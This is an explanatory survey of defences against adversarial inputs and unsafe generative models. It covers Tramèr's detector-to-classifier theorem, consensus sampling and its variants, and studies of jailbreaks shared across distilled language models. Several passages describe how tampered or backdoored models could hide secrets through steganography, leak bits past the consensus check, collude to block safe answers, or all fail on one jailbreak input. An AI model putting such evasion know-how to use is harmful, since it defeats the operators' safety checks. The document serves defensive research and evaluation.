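A detector may reject an altered image without penalty, but rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error. Suppose a detector rejects 6 of 100 unaltered images and misclassifies another 4, and an attacker can alter 15 of the remaining 90 so that the detector accepts and misclassifies them. The risk is 25%, so the robust accuracy with rejection is 75%.

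### From a detector to a classifier

The new classifier f uses the detector g as a ready-made part. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g gives a class, output that class.
2. If g rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and output the class g gives it.
3. If g rejects all of them, pick a class at random.

To see why this works, take a clean image x on which g is robust up to ε, and any x̂ within ε/2 of it. If g accepts x̂, its answer is y, because x̂ is well within ε. If g rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

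d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so g must answer y on x′ too. The classifier is therefore right up to ε/2 on every image where the detector was robust up to ε, which means that R(f, ε/2) ≤ R⊥(g, ε). Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every answer the detector gives.

Suppose the cat picture has a buffer zone between distances 2 and 5, beyond which the system answers "dog". The system is robust with rejection up to distance 5, so the search radius is half that, 2.5. From an image at distance 2.4, the search reaches at most 4.9 from the cat picture, so the only answer it can find is "cat". From an image at distance 3, it would reach 5.5 and might return "dog".

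Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier f that is right up to ε/2, build a detector that rejects x̂ if f's answer changes anywhere within ε/2 of x̂, and otherwise gives f's answer. A clean image gets its correct class, because f answers y throughout that range. For an altered image at a distance of at most ε, consider the point halfway between it and the original. There f answers y, so if the detector accepts the altered image, its answer must also be y. This detector has a lower clean accuracy than f, because it rejects every clean image that has an error of f nearby. (Tramèr states both theorems for any metric, but the converse needs a halfway point. One always exists for L2 and L-infinity, but not when distance is the number of changed pixels.)

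### Detecting errors and correcting them

The same argument is standard in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who checks that all three copies agree can detect one or two flipped bits, but one who picks the nearest valid message by majority vote can correct only one. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The images that the detector accepts in Tramèr's construction correspond to the valid messages.

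Finding the nearer of two valid messages is trivial, but the classifier has to search a region with perhaps 150,000 dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts. A gradient search may miss it, and no known method is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time. The converse is more practical because a certified classifier can replace the search. The detector rejects an image whenever the certificate fails, so it also rejects some safe images that the method cannot certify.

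The classifier that the theorem constructs is too slow to run, but it is still useful in proofs. If no classifier, however slow, can combine a certain clean accuracy with a certain robust accuracy at size ε, then no detector can combine them at size 2ε. (Tramèr's text has ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Results showing only that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not carry over to detectors, because the constructed classifier is itself slow.

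### A test for published claims

Tramèr compares two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier is 90% accurate under every change of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel value. The best known figure is about 79%, so most specialists would suspect a mistake. The second is that a detector achieves 90% with rejection at 8 steps. This sounds less remarkable, but by the theorem it implies the first claim if computing time is ignored.

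Tramèr then applied this test to 14 published detectors. When a paper gave only a false rejection rate and the share of attacks missed, he added these to the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper bound on the risk. For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, respectively, on CIFAR-10 at an L2 size of 4.0, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier reached a robust accuracy of 10% at a size of 2.0. On MNIST, the same detector had an L2 limit of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often substitute a different digit.

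Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any that existed. Miller and colleagues (2019) claimed 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 size of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. The claim for feature squeezing on ImageNet was at least 67% at 1.0, while the best classifier reached 54% at 0.5. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the best of the time. That is true of most of them, but one detector's claimed figure was only two points above the best classifier's (7% against 5%).

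The test treats each paper's figures as a claim about every possible attack, but many of the designers, including Xu and colleagues, had tried only a fixed set. Their figures can be accurate for those attacks without being a reliable guide to the worst case. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a claim is correct. "The Odds are Odd", a statistical test by Roth and colleagues (2019), passes because its 66% for 8 brightness steps is below the 79% that a classifier reached at 4, but its figure could still be wrong.

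Results for certified systems don't need this caution about attacks, and they fit the factor of two closely. One certified classifier guaranteed 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4 brightness steps and 33% at 8. A certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8 steps and 32% at 16. Both systems run at a practical speed, so with the methods of the time, rejection gained only about a factor of two.

### The same comparisons with current classifiers

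Classifiers have improved since 2022, more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 results in *RobustBench*, a ranking of robust classifiers kept by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, were 84.97% at an L2 size of 0.5 and 73.71% at 8 brightness steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking with ordinary ones and gives a slightly higher top figure of 75.28% at 8 steps. The newest of those 186 models dates from 2024.

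On ImageNet, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) certified 71.1% of images at an L2 size of 0.5. It used randomised smoothing, with an image generator to remove the added noise before classification. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% at 4 steps.

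The table compares these records with six of the claims. Besides Miller and colleagues and feature squeezing, it includes detectors by Yin and colleagues (2020), Lee and colleagues (2018), Ma and Liu (2019), and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017). Sizes given in steps are L-infinity limits.

| Detector | Claimed, with rejection | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Nearest current record |
|---|---|---|---|
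| Miller and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 75% at L2 2.9 | 30% at 1.45 | 85% at 0.5 |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90% at L2 1.7 | 66% at 0.85 | 85% at 0.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81% at 20 steps | 59% at 10 steps | 74% at 8 steps |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 67% at L2 1.0 | 54% at 0.5 | 71% at 0.5 |
| Ma and Liu, ImageNet | 68% at 2 steps | 55% at 1 step | 71% at 4 steps |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 76% at 10 steps | 30% at 5 steps | 71% at 4 steps |

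A classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the permitted alteration grows. The claims of Yin, of Lee, and of Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore still imply a breakthrough, because each exceeds the current record for a smaller alteration. No record exists at 1.45 to compare with the claim of Miller and colleagues. But the best 2021 classifier trained without outside images had 80.42% robust accuracy at an alteration size of 0.5, and the record at that size has since risen by less than five points, so a rise from 30% to 75% at 1.45 is hard to believe.

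The other two comparisons have reversed. One classifier now exceeds what feature squeezing implied, and another exceeds Ma and Liu's claim at four times the size. Both used outside data, however, whereas Tramèr's construction uses only the images that trained the detector. Without outside data, the best certified figure that Carlini and colleagues list at an L2 size of 0.5 is 57.0%, below 67%.

Uncertified classifiers probably close that gap. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet alone that correctly classified 72.5% of clean images and 50.4% under perturbations of L2 size 2. A straight line between those two points gives 67% at size 0.5, the figure that feature squeezing implied. By this rough estimate, the feature squeezing claim is no longer unusual. That doesn't repair the defence, which attackers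 have beaten on smaller images.

Comparing only robust accuracy may even make the detectors that fail the test look better than they should, because the classifier built from a detector keeps the detector's clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the ten most robust models were on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on clean CIFAR-10 images, and 13.1 points less on ImageNet.

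### What the theorem means for agreement checks

An agreement check is a detector in Tramèr's sense, since it takes an image and returns a class or ⊥. The theorem applies to unanimity, to k of m votes, and to thresholds on distances or ranks, as long as the rule always gives the same output for the same image. Tramèr notes that it extends easily to random rules. It applies to any number of members, however they differ.

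A designer may take several ordinary networks, each of which can be fooled by a tiny alteration, and claim that no alteration up to ε will make them all give the same wrong answer. If the networks also agree on most clean images, the theorem implies that a slow search could turn them into a robust classifier without adversarial training. Ordinary training has never produced such a classifier on photographs, so the claim needs strong evidence.

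The certified ensemble of Jonas and Evans passes the test easily. For at least 75.6% of digits, their ten networks had a certificate and all gave the right answer on the clean image. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then be right on that many digits when no pixel changes by more than 0.05 of the full range. The adversarially trained classifier that Tramèr used for comparison reached 94% with pixel changes of up to 0.25.

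The theorem does not cover claims that rest on secrecy, because robust risk counts an image as lost if a harmful alteration exists, whether or not anyone can find it. Under the momentum attack at 13 brightness steps, BUZz's eight networks kept a robust accuracy with rejection of about 71% on CIFAR-10. This does not imply that a classifier could reach 71% accuracy against alterations half that size, because the construction's search has access to the system and might find wrong answers that the attacker missed. The theorem therefore neither supports nor discredits the black-box result, but it would apply if someone claimed the same figure against an attacker who knows the parameters.

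The theorem also does not cover patch defences, because the size of a patch is not a metric. If one sticker is added to the top left corner of a photograph and then another of the same size to the bottom right, each step changes one small region, but a single patch covering both changes would span nearly the whole picture. The "distance" from start to finish is far more than the sum of the two steps, which violates the triangle inequality that the proof relies on. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

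### Could slow computation make the difference?

One objection is that the theorem yields only a classifier too slow to use. Perhaps detecting an attack is quick but undoing it takes enormous computation. A claimed detection result could then be true without implying anything surprising, because nobody has ever run a classifier that slow.

Tramèr says he cannot rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved, for an artificial task with two bell-shaped clouds of points, that greater robustness requires more examples, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is achieving the same on new images. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only after training, which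 should help less than unlimited computation during training would. Tramèr concedes the objection for certified systems, because a program given enough time could certify any robust classifier by checking every allowed alteration.

The later ImageNet records fit his view fairly well. The certified result of Carlini and colleagues uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image, but earlier smoothing methods also relied on many noisy copies and reached at most 57.0% without outside data.

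Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that computation after seeing the input can help in at least one task. In this task, each correct answer carries a long step-by-step calculation further and then serves as a new question. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers until the calculation goes further than the training budget could have reached, and can use encryption to hide how far along a question is. Every published model of limited size eventually fails, but a defender can avoid this by waiting for the question and then computing the next steps, which takes only about the square root of the training budget.

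The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and a task constructed for it, and its attacker may submit any input, not just one close to an original. It therefore shows that Tramèr's answer cannot hold for every task, but it does not show that slow computation helps with photographs. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of image defences that do extra work on each input, in which none improved on fixed models and all needed more computation to run. They also cite experiments in which language models that reasoned for longer resisted more attacks, with exceptions.

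Their task is generative, meaning that a question can have many valid answers. For classification, they proved that every learnable task has either a defence or an attack that transfers to all sufficiently small defenders, provided the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's resources. That proof uses disagreement as a warning sign, because an image has one correct class and so at least one of two disagreeing models is wrong. In a generative task, disagreement doesn't show that either model is wrong.

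## Consensus sampling: agreement among generative models

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so two classifiers that both recognise a dog give the same output. Generative models, which write text or draw pictures, have no such list. Even two copies of one language model will almost never write the same long answer, because each copy picks every token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. If the copies chose the same next token 80% of the time, they would write the same 200-token answer with probability 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁰. A rule requiring identical answers would reject nearly everything, even without an attacker.

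Consensus sampling, which Adam Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir proposed in November 2025, compares probabilities instead. A generative model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, including answers it did not generate. In a talk titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) pointed out that nobody can look at a picture of a cat and work out how likely they would have been to draw exactly that picture. A model can calculate this probability, so the system has one model generate an answer and then checks how likely the others were to generate it.

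Consensus sampling is meant to protect against unsafe models more than against altered inputs. A model that someone has tampered with, or whose training went wrong, might write working code with a hidden security hole or hide a secret message in an innocent-looking picture (steganography). Cryptographers have shown that no efficient inspection can reliably detect some of these harms. Consensus sampling relies on agreement among models instead of inspecting their outputs.

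### The algorithm

Let there be k models (k now counts models, not votes), and let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives to answer y for the prompt in question. The operator chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the largest number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
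3. Accept y with probability (mean of the s smallest of these values) / (mean of all k).

If the system rejects y, it starts a new round. After R failed rounds it outputs ⊥, which the designers call abstaining.

Suppose there are three possible answers, a, b and u, and u is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 never output u, model 3 usually does, and s = 2.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of the two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
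|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3/4 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The mean of all three is also the chance that a randomly chosen model produces a given answer. A round therefore outputs a with probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 20% and b with probability 0.4 × 3/4 = 30%, and it fails the other 50% of the time. With R = 3, the system abstains 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time and never outputs u. Sampling from a randomly chosen model without the consensus check would output u 30% of the time.

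The system never accepts an answer if s or more models give it zero probability, so every accepted answer has some support from at least k − s + 1 models. With s = 1, all k models must support the answer, as under a unanimity rule, while with s = k the system accepts everything. A higher s is therefore more lenient and requires a stronger assumption about how many models are safe.

### Why the risk has a limit

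Let U be any set of unsafe answers, and call the probability that a model's answer falls in U its risk. The system's risk is at most R times the mean risk of the s safest models. The proof is short:

1. In any one round, the system outputs a given answer y with probability (mean of all k) × (mean of the s smallest) / (mean of all k), which is just the mean of the s smallest probabilities.
2. The s smallest of k numbers never add up to more than any other s of them. The result of step 1 is therefore at most the mean probability that the s safest models give to y.
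3. Adding this up over every y in U shows that a round outputs an unsafe answer with probability at most the mean risk of the s safest models.
4. There are at most R rounds, so the total is at most R times that.

Consensus sampling doesn't require knowing which models or answers are safe. Step 2 holds even if the s smallest values come from different models for different answers.

The factor R is a worst-case multiplier. A later round takes place only if the earlier ones failed, so the true multiplier is the average number of rounds, which is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 in the example. But unsafe models can make rounds fail more often, so only the bound R is guaranteed in advance.

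Such a multiplier matters more for harms that are already fairly likely. Kalai suggested that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, might have a 5% chance of working on current models, and multiplying that by ten leaves little protection. The multiplier matters much less for hidden messages, because an ordinary picture contains a particular 67-bit secret by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁷, and R = 4 raises the bound only to 2⁻⁶⁵.

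There is also a proven limit on the unsafe models' influence. The system behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R candidate answers and the unsafe models could only choose which one to release, or release none. This choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information, which is 2 bits when R = 3.

This limit applies to each answer separately. At 2 bits an answer, unsafe models could in principle leak a 67-bit number over 34 answers, and the designers warn that leaks can add up. The copyright method that inspired theirs has the same gap. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) trained two models on separate data, so that a protected work could appear in the training data of only one. That setup corresponds to s = 1. The method then favoured output that both models could have produced. According to *Blameless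 Users in a Clean Room* (2025), its guarantee covers a single prompt written independently of the training data, and gives no protection against a user who sends many prompts.

### Altered prompts

The theorem holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has altered, but it compares the system's risk with that of the s safest models on the same prompt. If the alteration misleads only k − s of the models, the remaining s still keep the risk low. Someone who plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, would likewise have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

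Some jailbreaks work on many models at once, regardless of how they were trained, and the designers concede that these defeat the assumption. If a prompt makes every model likely to give harmful instructions, the bound is R times a large number. The system might still abstain if the models word their harmful answers so differently that no answer is probable under enough of the other models, but the proof does not guarantee this.

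### Abstention depends on overlap

Let Z be the chance that a round succeeds. The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, and Z depends on how much probability the models put on the same answers. The designers define the overlap of a set S of models as

Δ(S) = Σ_y minᵢ∈S pᵢ(y),

which is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. Identical models always accept each other's answers, even though they would hardly ever write the same one.

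If more than half of the models are safe, the abstention rate is at most (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ, whatever the others do. In the example, models 1 and 2 have an overlap Δ of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the limit is (1 − 0.9/2)³, or 16.6%. Model 3 can raise the abstention rate to this limit by always writing u. It then blocks more good answers, but it still cannot get u accepted.

With a smaller overlap of 0.2, the limit becomes 0.9ᴿ. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the guaranteed multiplier on risk to 44. The designers proved that, for the same models, any rule that abstains less often has a larger worst-case multiplier.

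Two harmless models can have very little overlap. Suppose that at certain places in a text, one model uses a comma 60% of the time and a dash 40%, while another does the reverse. With one such place, their overlap is 0.8. With 200 independent ones, it is about 0.004, and a system of these two models with s = 1 and R = 20 would abstain about 92% of the time. Real models may overlap more, because if dashes appear earlier in a text, a model tends to keep using them, even if it would otherwise favour commas. But the designers cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues as evidence that separately trained models overlap little on long texts, even when the training method is the same.

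Models can agree more easily on short, tightly specified answers. If two models are both confident that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", their output distributions overlap almost completely. The designers also suggest steering all the models towards one standard way of answering. For example, large models could write short hints for a small, trusted model, which would then write the answer.

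Another option is to multiply the acceptance chance by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the risk bound by 2ᴸ. With L = 10 the factor is 1,024, which is acceptable for a 67-bit secret but makes the bound useless for jailbreaks.

### The designers' experiments

The first experiment replaced real models with simple sources of random 64-bit strings. One safe source set each bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the other set each bit to 1 with 52% probability, and the unsafe source fixed some bits to encode a secret of 1 to 16 bits. As the theory predicts, consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more than short ones. A one-bit secret appears in about half of all harmless strings, so there is no reason to block it.

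The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open image generator, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources produced ordinary pictures. The third hid an invented 20-digit credit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its pictures. With s = 2, consensus sampling never released a picture with a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would release one a third of the time. With only 30 prompts, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

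The abstention rates are easy to predict. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so both gave any ordinary picture the same probability p, while the third source gave it zero. The chance of accepting an ordinary picture is therefore (p/2) / (2p/3) = 3/4. Two thirds of the pictures are ordinary, so a round succeeds half the time.

| Rounds allowed | Abstention rate, measured | Abstention rate, predicted |
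|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.25% |

The measurements fit the prediction within the error expected from 30 prompts. But the experiment, which its designers call a sanity check, uses the same model twice, so the safe sources overlap completely and the main practical difficulty doesn't arise.

With k models, each request requires at most R generated answers and Rk probability calculations. Three models with R = 4 need at most 4 answers and 12 calculations. Scoring a finished text is usually much faster than writing it, because a language model can process all the tokens at once. Access can be a greater obstacle than computing time, because the operator needs each model's probability for text that other models wrote, and many commercial services do not provide these probabilities.

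### Replacing abstention with a last resort

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful for ordinary work such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. They also point out that unsafe models can work together to give good answers a very low probability, which makes the system reject those answers. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, first released in December 2025, always gives an answer.

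This variant runs the same R rounds but records every rejected answer along with its acceptance chance. If all the rounds fail, it enters the trace phase and selects the s rejected answers with the highest acceptance chances (or all of them, if R is smaller than s). For each selected answer, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave that answer, and it outputs the answer with the highest total. Because only the largest probabilities count, an unsafe model can no longer block a good answer by giving it a low probability.

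It also means that an unsafe model can promote a bad answer by giving it a high probability. In the example with a, b and u, each round produces and rejects a with probability 0.1, b with probability 0.1 and u with probability 0.3. The trace phase keeps two of the three rejected answers, and u is among them whenever it came up at least twice. u then wins because its largest probability is 0.9, against 0.6 for b and 0.5 for a. This happens in 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.2 = 8.1% of all runs. The original algorithm abstains in 12.5% of runs and never outputs u, so the change turns most of those abstentions into unsafe answers.

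Cui and colleagues prove that the risk is at most

R · μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ,

where μ is the mean risk of the safe models and ρ is the chance that the trace phase outputs an unsafe answer. They treat the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)ᴿ is exactly the original algorithm's abstention rate. It is negligible only when the original would hardly ever abstain, and then there is little need for a trace phase. When the models overlap very little, Z is close to zero, (1 − Z)ᴿ is close to 1, and the bound says almost nothing.

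The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* are simulations. The output probabilities of three small Qwen models on collections of harmful requests represent safe models, and altered versions of these probabilities represent unsafe ones. The main measure, the safe rate, is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so an abstention counts as a failure. The paper also reports abstention rates, and subtracting both rates from 100% gives the share of requests that an unsafe model answered.

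| Unsafe models | Original: safe model answers | Original: unsafe model answers | Original: abstains | Reliable version: safe model answers | Reliable version: unsafe model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% | 82.88% | 17.12% |
| Half | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% | 81.49% | 18.51% |
| Working together | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% | 67.90% | 32.10% |

Cui and colleagues describe the result as a fivefold increase in safety. Their version answers far more requests, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models (83% against 72% in the first row). But the share of all requests answered by an unsafe model roughly doubles in the first and last rows, so the original is safer for an operator who can pass unanswered requests to a person. The measure is also only a proxy for safety, because an unsafe model can write a harmless answer, as model 3 does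 in the example when it writes b.

One proposed addition to consensus sampling removes a model from later decisions on similar tasks if it gave the highest probability to an answer that later proved unsafe. In simulations, about 90% of the models flagged this way were unsafe. A second addition, for services that hide their probabilities, asks each model to score each candidate answer instead. These scores are the models' own ratings, not the probabilities that the original proof relies on.

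### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested consensus sampling on language models with real differences. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. They wanted to keep a skill that can be learned from several datasets while removing unwanted behaviours that come from only some of them.

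The simplest test used two copies of Qwen3-8B, both fine-tuned to end every answer with a joke. One copy also learned to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling with up to 64 rounds abstained on all 64 requests. Almost every answer opened with a word that the other model would practically never use there, so the whole answer's probability under that model was close to zero, however likely the rest of it was.

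A second test used four models fine-tuned to sort the same voice-assistant commands by what the user wanted. One to three of them had also learned to give bad medical advice. With s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, the system returned 321 to 326 of 360 command answers, but only one or two of 80 medical answers. Across the three mixtures of models, it accepted four medical answers in roughly 4,700 attempts. The command answers were short and had a fixed format, and their higher acceptance rate fits the designers' expectation that such answers overlap more.

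When only one of the four models gave bad advice, Narang and colleagues also tried s = 3, which assumes that three models are safe. The system then returned 78 of 80 medical answers, and one of the 78 was bad. This success depends on the operator's assumption being correct. The three safe models also shared training data and differed only in the random numbers used in training, so they probably overlapped more than models from different companies would.

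With s = 1, the method can work even when most of the models are unsafe. In another experiment, five of six models were trained on bad medical advice and one on good advice. Consensus sampling answered 89 of 320 medical requests, and two of those answers were bad. A single model trained on all the data gave 28 bad answers to the same 320 requests.

Consensus sampling did less well with hidden preferences. Two models had acquired a preference for pandas or eagles through training on lists of numbers that never mentioned an animal. Consensus sampling rarely abstained on questions about a favourite animal, but it kept more of the preference than one of the alternatives did. Even before this training, the base model named eagles about 20% of the time. The method has a good chance of accepting an answer if the other model also assigns it a fairly high probability, and when the safe models' risk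 is already 20%, a bound of R times that risk gives no useful guarantee.

Narang and colleagues therefore apply the agreement rule at every token, which lets the system drop a disputed word without discarding the whole answer. Their minimum rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, then scales these values to sum to 1. In the test with "Eagle:" and "Topaz:", this rule kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and never produced either prefix.

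Scaling at every token loses most of the guarantee. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.95, scaling can raise a token's probability by a factor of 1/0.95. Over 200 such tokens, the factor for a whole answer can reach (1/0.95)²⁰⁰, or about 28,000, whereas consensus sampling limits it to R. Vyas and colleagues had also run their copyright method token by token, on two language models trained on separate web text. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either one, but their argument that it would seldom reproduce a protected passage relied on assumptions that they said would not strictly hold.

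The next table shows the number of bad medical answers out of 80 for three token-level rules, all of which produced an answer to every request. The quorum rule uses the third-highest of the four models' probabilities for each token, so a token scores high only if at least three models give it a high probability. The base-relative rule changes the original model's probabilities only where all four fine-tuned models moved them in the same direction.

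| Models trained on bad advice | Minimum | Quorum of three | Base-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Two of four | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Three of four | 13 | 36 | 3 |

The quorum rule did best with one bad model and worst with three, as expected, since three models can satisfy it by themselves. The minimum rule is stricter in principle but gave more bad answers than the quorum rule when only one model was bad, probably because one model can lower the probability of any good token, and the scaling then shifts probability to the remaining tokens. The base-relative rule gave few bad answers throughout because it falls back on the original model, which gave one bad answer in 80. It therefore needs a trustworthy original model, which consensus sampling does not.

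Running several models for every token takes a lot of computation, so Narang and colleagues used the combined models to generate training data for a single new model. In the joke test, the new model kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers and never used the prefixes. They did not test the method against data suppliers who know the rule and adapt to it, and they warn that one supplier posing as several could create the agreement the method relies on.

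## Shared weaknesses in pools of language models

Consensus sampling protects against an altered prompt only if enough of the models stay safe on that same prompt. This is less likely when the models have learned from a common source. Developers often train a language model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model, a practice known as distillation, and a few teachers have shaped many of the models that anyone can download. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of distillation on whole pools of models by estimating how few inputs an attacker needs to make a given share of a pool fail.

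### Counting inputs as a set-cover problem

Take a pool of M models and one starting input. For each allowed alteration x′, let C(x′) be the set of models that fail on it. The attacker wants a collection V of altered inputs such that at least a share 1 − δ of the models fails on one or more of them. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the size of the smallest such collection, divided by the number of models:

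SAR₁₋δ = (1/M) · min{ |V| : the sets C(x′) for x′ in V together contain at least (1 − δ)M models }.

With δ = 0, every model has to fail. The lowest possible value is 1/M, which means a single input is enough. The highest is 1, which means either that each model needs its own input or that no collection of inputs works.

Solving a set-cover problem means finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are models, and each set contains the models that one altered input breaks. Suppose a pool has six models. One input breaks models 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first two inputs cover the pool, so SAR is 2/6.

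Finding the smallest collection is NP-hard in general, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy search. It looks for an input that breaks as many of the remaining models as possible, removes those models and repeats. In the example, the search would start with the third input, which breaks four models. It would then need both of the others, so it would report three inputs when two are enough.

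The size of this error has a limit. Let k* be the smallest number of inputs that breaks the required τ models, and suppose r of these still have to be broken. The k* best inputs can break them between them, so at least one of those inputs breaks r/k* or more. If the attack always breaks at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible input would break, each round shrinks the remainder by a factor of 1 − α/k* or better. The number of inputs found is therefore at most

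(1 + ln τ / α) · k*.

For eight models and a perfect attack (α = 1), this is about 3.1 times the true minimum. But nobody can observe α in practice, and no efficient attack can guarantee a positive α for every network, because it would solve another NP-hard problem. So every published count is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

### One input or several

An agreement check works on one input at a time, so the attacker needs a single input that fools enough members to meet the threshold. If the rule requires unanimity, an input that fools six members of a larger pool fails just as one that fools two does.

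The average number of inputs an attacker needs to make every member of a pool fail can be misleading. Suppose the attacker needs three inputs for every request to one pool, while a second pool takes one input for half its requests and five for the other half. Both pools average three, but only in the second can a single input make all the members fail together, which it does on half the requests.

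### Digit classifiers with a shared teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first built three pools of 20 classifiers for MNIST's handwritten digits. In the least diverse pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. In the middle pool, they also differed in training samples, image distortions and other training settings. The most diverse pool added different designs, mostly convolutional networks. When no pixel could change by more than 5% of the full range, the most diverse pool took substantially more inputs to break than the other two, and it kept an advantage when larger changes were allowed.

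Some of this advantage may have come from stronger members. The most diverse pool was also the most accurate (99.2% on average, against 98.0% and 98.3% for the other two), and its convolutional networks may have been harder to fool individually.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating what the models share. One teacher network labelled 240,000 further digits, and all 20 members of a diverse pool trained on those labels. It then took substantially fewer inputs to break 85% of the pool, or 17 models. Attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so testing each model separately would have missed the change.

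### Language models before and after a shared teacher

The language-model experiments used 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. A model failed if a separate classifier judged its response harmful. The smaller of the two main pools had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the larger had eight models from five developers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained every model in each pool on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and then on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean number of inputs their attack needed to break every model and to break a bare majority.

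| Models that must fail | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Four of six | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| All eight | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Five of eight | 2.72 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the damage in the larger pool and Claude Opus 4.6 caused most of it in the smaller one, so neither teacher was consistently worse. The researchers report the same trends with other attack methods.

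The means give only a range for how often a single input was enough. Every request takes at least one input by definition, so a mean of 1.728 implies that one input broke all six models on at least 27% of requests. The share could be as high as 85%. For the eight-model pool after both teachers, it could be between 0% and 60%. The figures for breaking a majority are more informative. After both teachers, one input broke four of the six models on at least 92% of requests, compared with between 38% and 88% in the original pool.

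These lower limits may be too high, because the researchers count a model that fails on the unaltered request as broken without an attack. If some requests therefore counted as needing no input, the 27% and 92% figures fall to 14% and 46%. Such failures were probably common in the six-model pool, whose models started as base models without safety training.

Even when models fail together, consensus sampling might still reject their harmful responses if the models word them differently. The results apply more directly to a system in which the models vote on whether to refuse a request, because every model that fails casts the same wrong vote.

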